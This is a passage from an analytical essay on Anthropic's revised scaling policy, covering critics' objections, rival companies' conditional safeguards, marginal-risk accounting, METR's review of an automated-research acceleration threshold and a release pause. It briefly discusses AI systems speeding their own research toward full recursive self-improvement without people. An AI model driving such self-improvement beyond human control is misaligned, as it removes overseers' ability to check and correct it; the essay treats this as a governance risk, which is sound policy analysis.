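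Karnofsky's other argument was about honesty. If declaring a threshold crossed could halt the company's business, everyone who interprets the tests has a reason to find that the model falls just short. Boeing's engineers had a similar reason to rate a fault in the 737 MAX's software as less than catastrophic. A company may be tempted to weaken a test that could force it to stop, but it would probably keep the test intact if a bad result didn't require it to stop. Critics will want to know what the company does after a bad result.

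### What the critics say

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveyed the arguments about AI 2040, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, an engineer might have turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause, and she can't easily reverse that decision years later.

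Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true. Earlier versions stated that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But he also concedes that people could easily think the company was making commitments it could not later abandon.

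Anthropic's recruiting strengthens the complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many candidates joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they rejected, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as well as he believes, employees' trust in Anthropic's promises is one of the company's main means of improving the industry. Breaking a promise weakens that trust, and competitors may also conclude that they can drop a practice once it becomes expensive.

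A second complaint is that Anthropic can easily recommend a standard that binds nobody, such as security against the world's best spies, because it doesn't have to meet it. But legislators could copy the recommendations for the industry into law. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have already built on companies' safety frameworks. Journalists can also ask Anthropic which of the recommendations it meets. The company has also promised to admit when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes have to publish an unfavorable assessment of itself.

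The third complaint concerns political will. Anthropic's case for its policy depends on governments not requiring the standard of everyone, but the company has some influence over what governments do. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that in June 2026 the company suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. That autumn Politico obtained a bill the company had drafted. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes its test for blocking a model, which is a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those thresholds are far below the scale of the catastrophes in the company's policy. But if officials had to prove the threat before blocking a model, the burden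 of proof would be the opposite of the one in the industry column. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

Investors have heard something milder. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, so the filing is weak evidence of what the company believes, but it is better evidence of what investors learned from it. A company can't fairly plan around weak political will while telling some of the most powerful people in the economy that little is unusual. To his credit, Amodei campaigns for laws that would slow AI down. But he also calls pausing AI development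 "both infeasible and undesirable", and hearing this from the head of a leading AI company makes a pause slightly less feasible.

### Similar clauses at other companies

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

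Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is closer to Anthropic's two columns. It recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It also warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's safeguards apply until a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's full standard applies only once rivals behave well or Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody knows how careful the rivals are, OpenAI's rule keeps its safeguards in place, but Anthropic's does not require its full standard. OpenAI's clause could still weaken safeguards across the industry. One careless release could let several companies relax their requirements, and each company would then judge its next models against a market that included the others' relaxed requirements.

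Judging models by marginal risk can let danger build up from one model to the next, as Ziosi and colleagues warned. Even at a single moment, companies' estimates can leave out risk they create together. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1 percent without advanced AI, 4 percent if either of two companies releases its model, and 4.4 percent if both do. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.4 points, given the other's. Together they have added 3.4 points, but their estimates add up to only 0.8, so neither takes responsibility for the remaining 2.6, just as neither of Estlund's golfing doctors was individually to blame for the patient's death.

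Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. If the company thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its marginal contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how it used the comparison. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. In the example, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the high total as well as report the 0.4 points. But the policy sets no total at which the marginal argument stops being acceptable.

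### The threshold is met

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence, including a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

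Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. When so much depends on such a small difference, even honest people may round in the convenient direction, as Karnofsky feared. His remedy was to make the declaration less burdensome. Anthropic had done this six months before the August report, yet METR thought the report's public version understated the acceleration.

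METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast also makes sense because test results lag behind the research that produces them. On November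 2 Anthropic had admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterward.

The forecast is hard for outsiders to judge, though. Zinner found no announcement apart from the filing, in which Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects them to make progress. Anthropic also removed its forecasts for future models from what METR could publish, saying such details could help other developers.

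Anthropic declared the threshold met nine months after it weakened the consequences, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. The critics can explain this by how little the declaration requires. Under the earlier promise, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached such a threshold without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, it must follow its own plan and get an outside review when it publishes a heavily redacted report on models above the threshold. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

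In November the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Tegmark, criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The signers of a November 18 statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause alone. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Agreement between opposed groups gives their criticism some weight, although some signers may object more to Anthropic's inconsistency than to the danger.

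Anthropic could accept much of this verdict without contradicting its policy. Anthropic describes what would keep the risk low and writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. The remaining disagreement is about whether a company that cannot guarantee the safety of such AI should keep developing it.

### Pausing releases but not research

In an essay published on November 30, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy and denied that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit the speed of AI progress to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. The same day, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models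 to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic's plan for the threshold did not require this pause, and the pause did not depend on any competitor agreeing to it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the pause went further than he expected. This also weakens the claim that a company without a binding promise will never give up anything important. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders can't hold the company to a condition it never promised to meet.

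The pause also covers releases, while the automated-research threshold is mainly about what happens inside the company. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its successor. In its October 19 roadmap, Anthropic acknowledged that rules about releasing dangerous models may need to be supplemented with measures on the pace of research, and promised a policy framework on this by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

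Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The industry column would require a developer to show that its AI is safe before going ahead. Anthropic may go a long time without either showing that its models are safe or concluding that safe AI is impossible. During that time, Amodei's test allows the company to continue, but its recommended standard does not.
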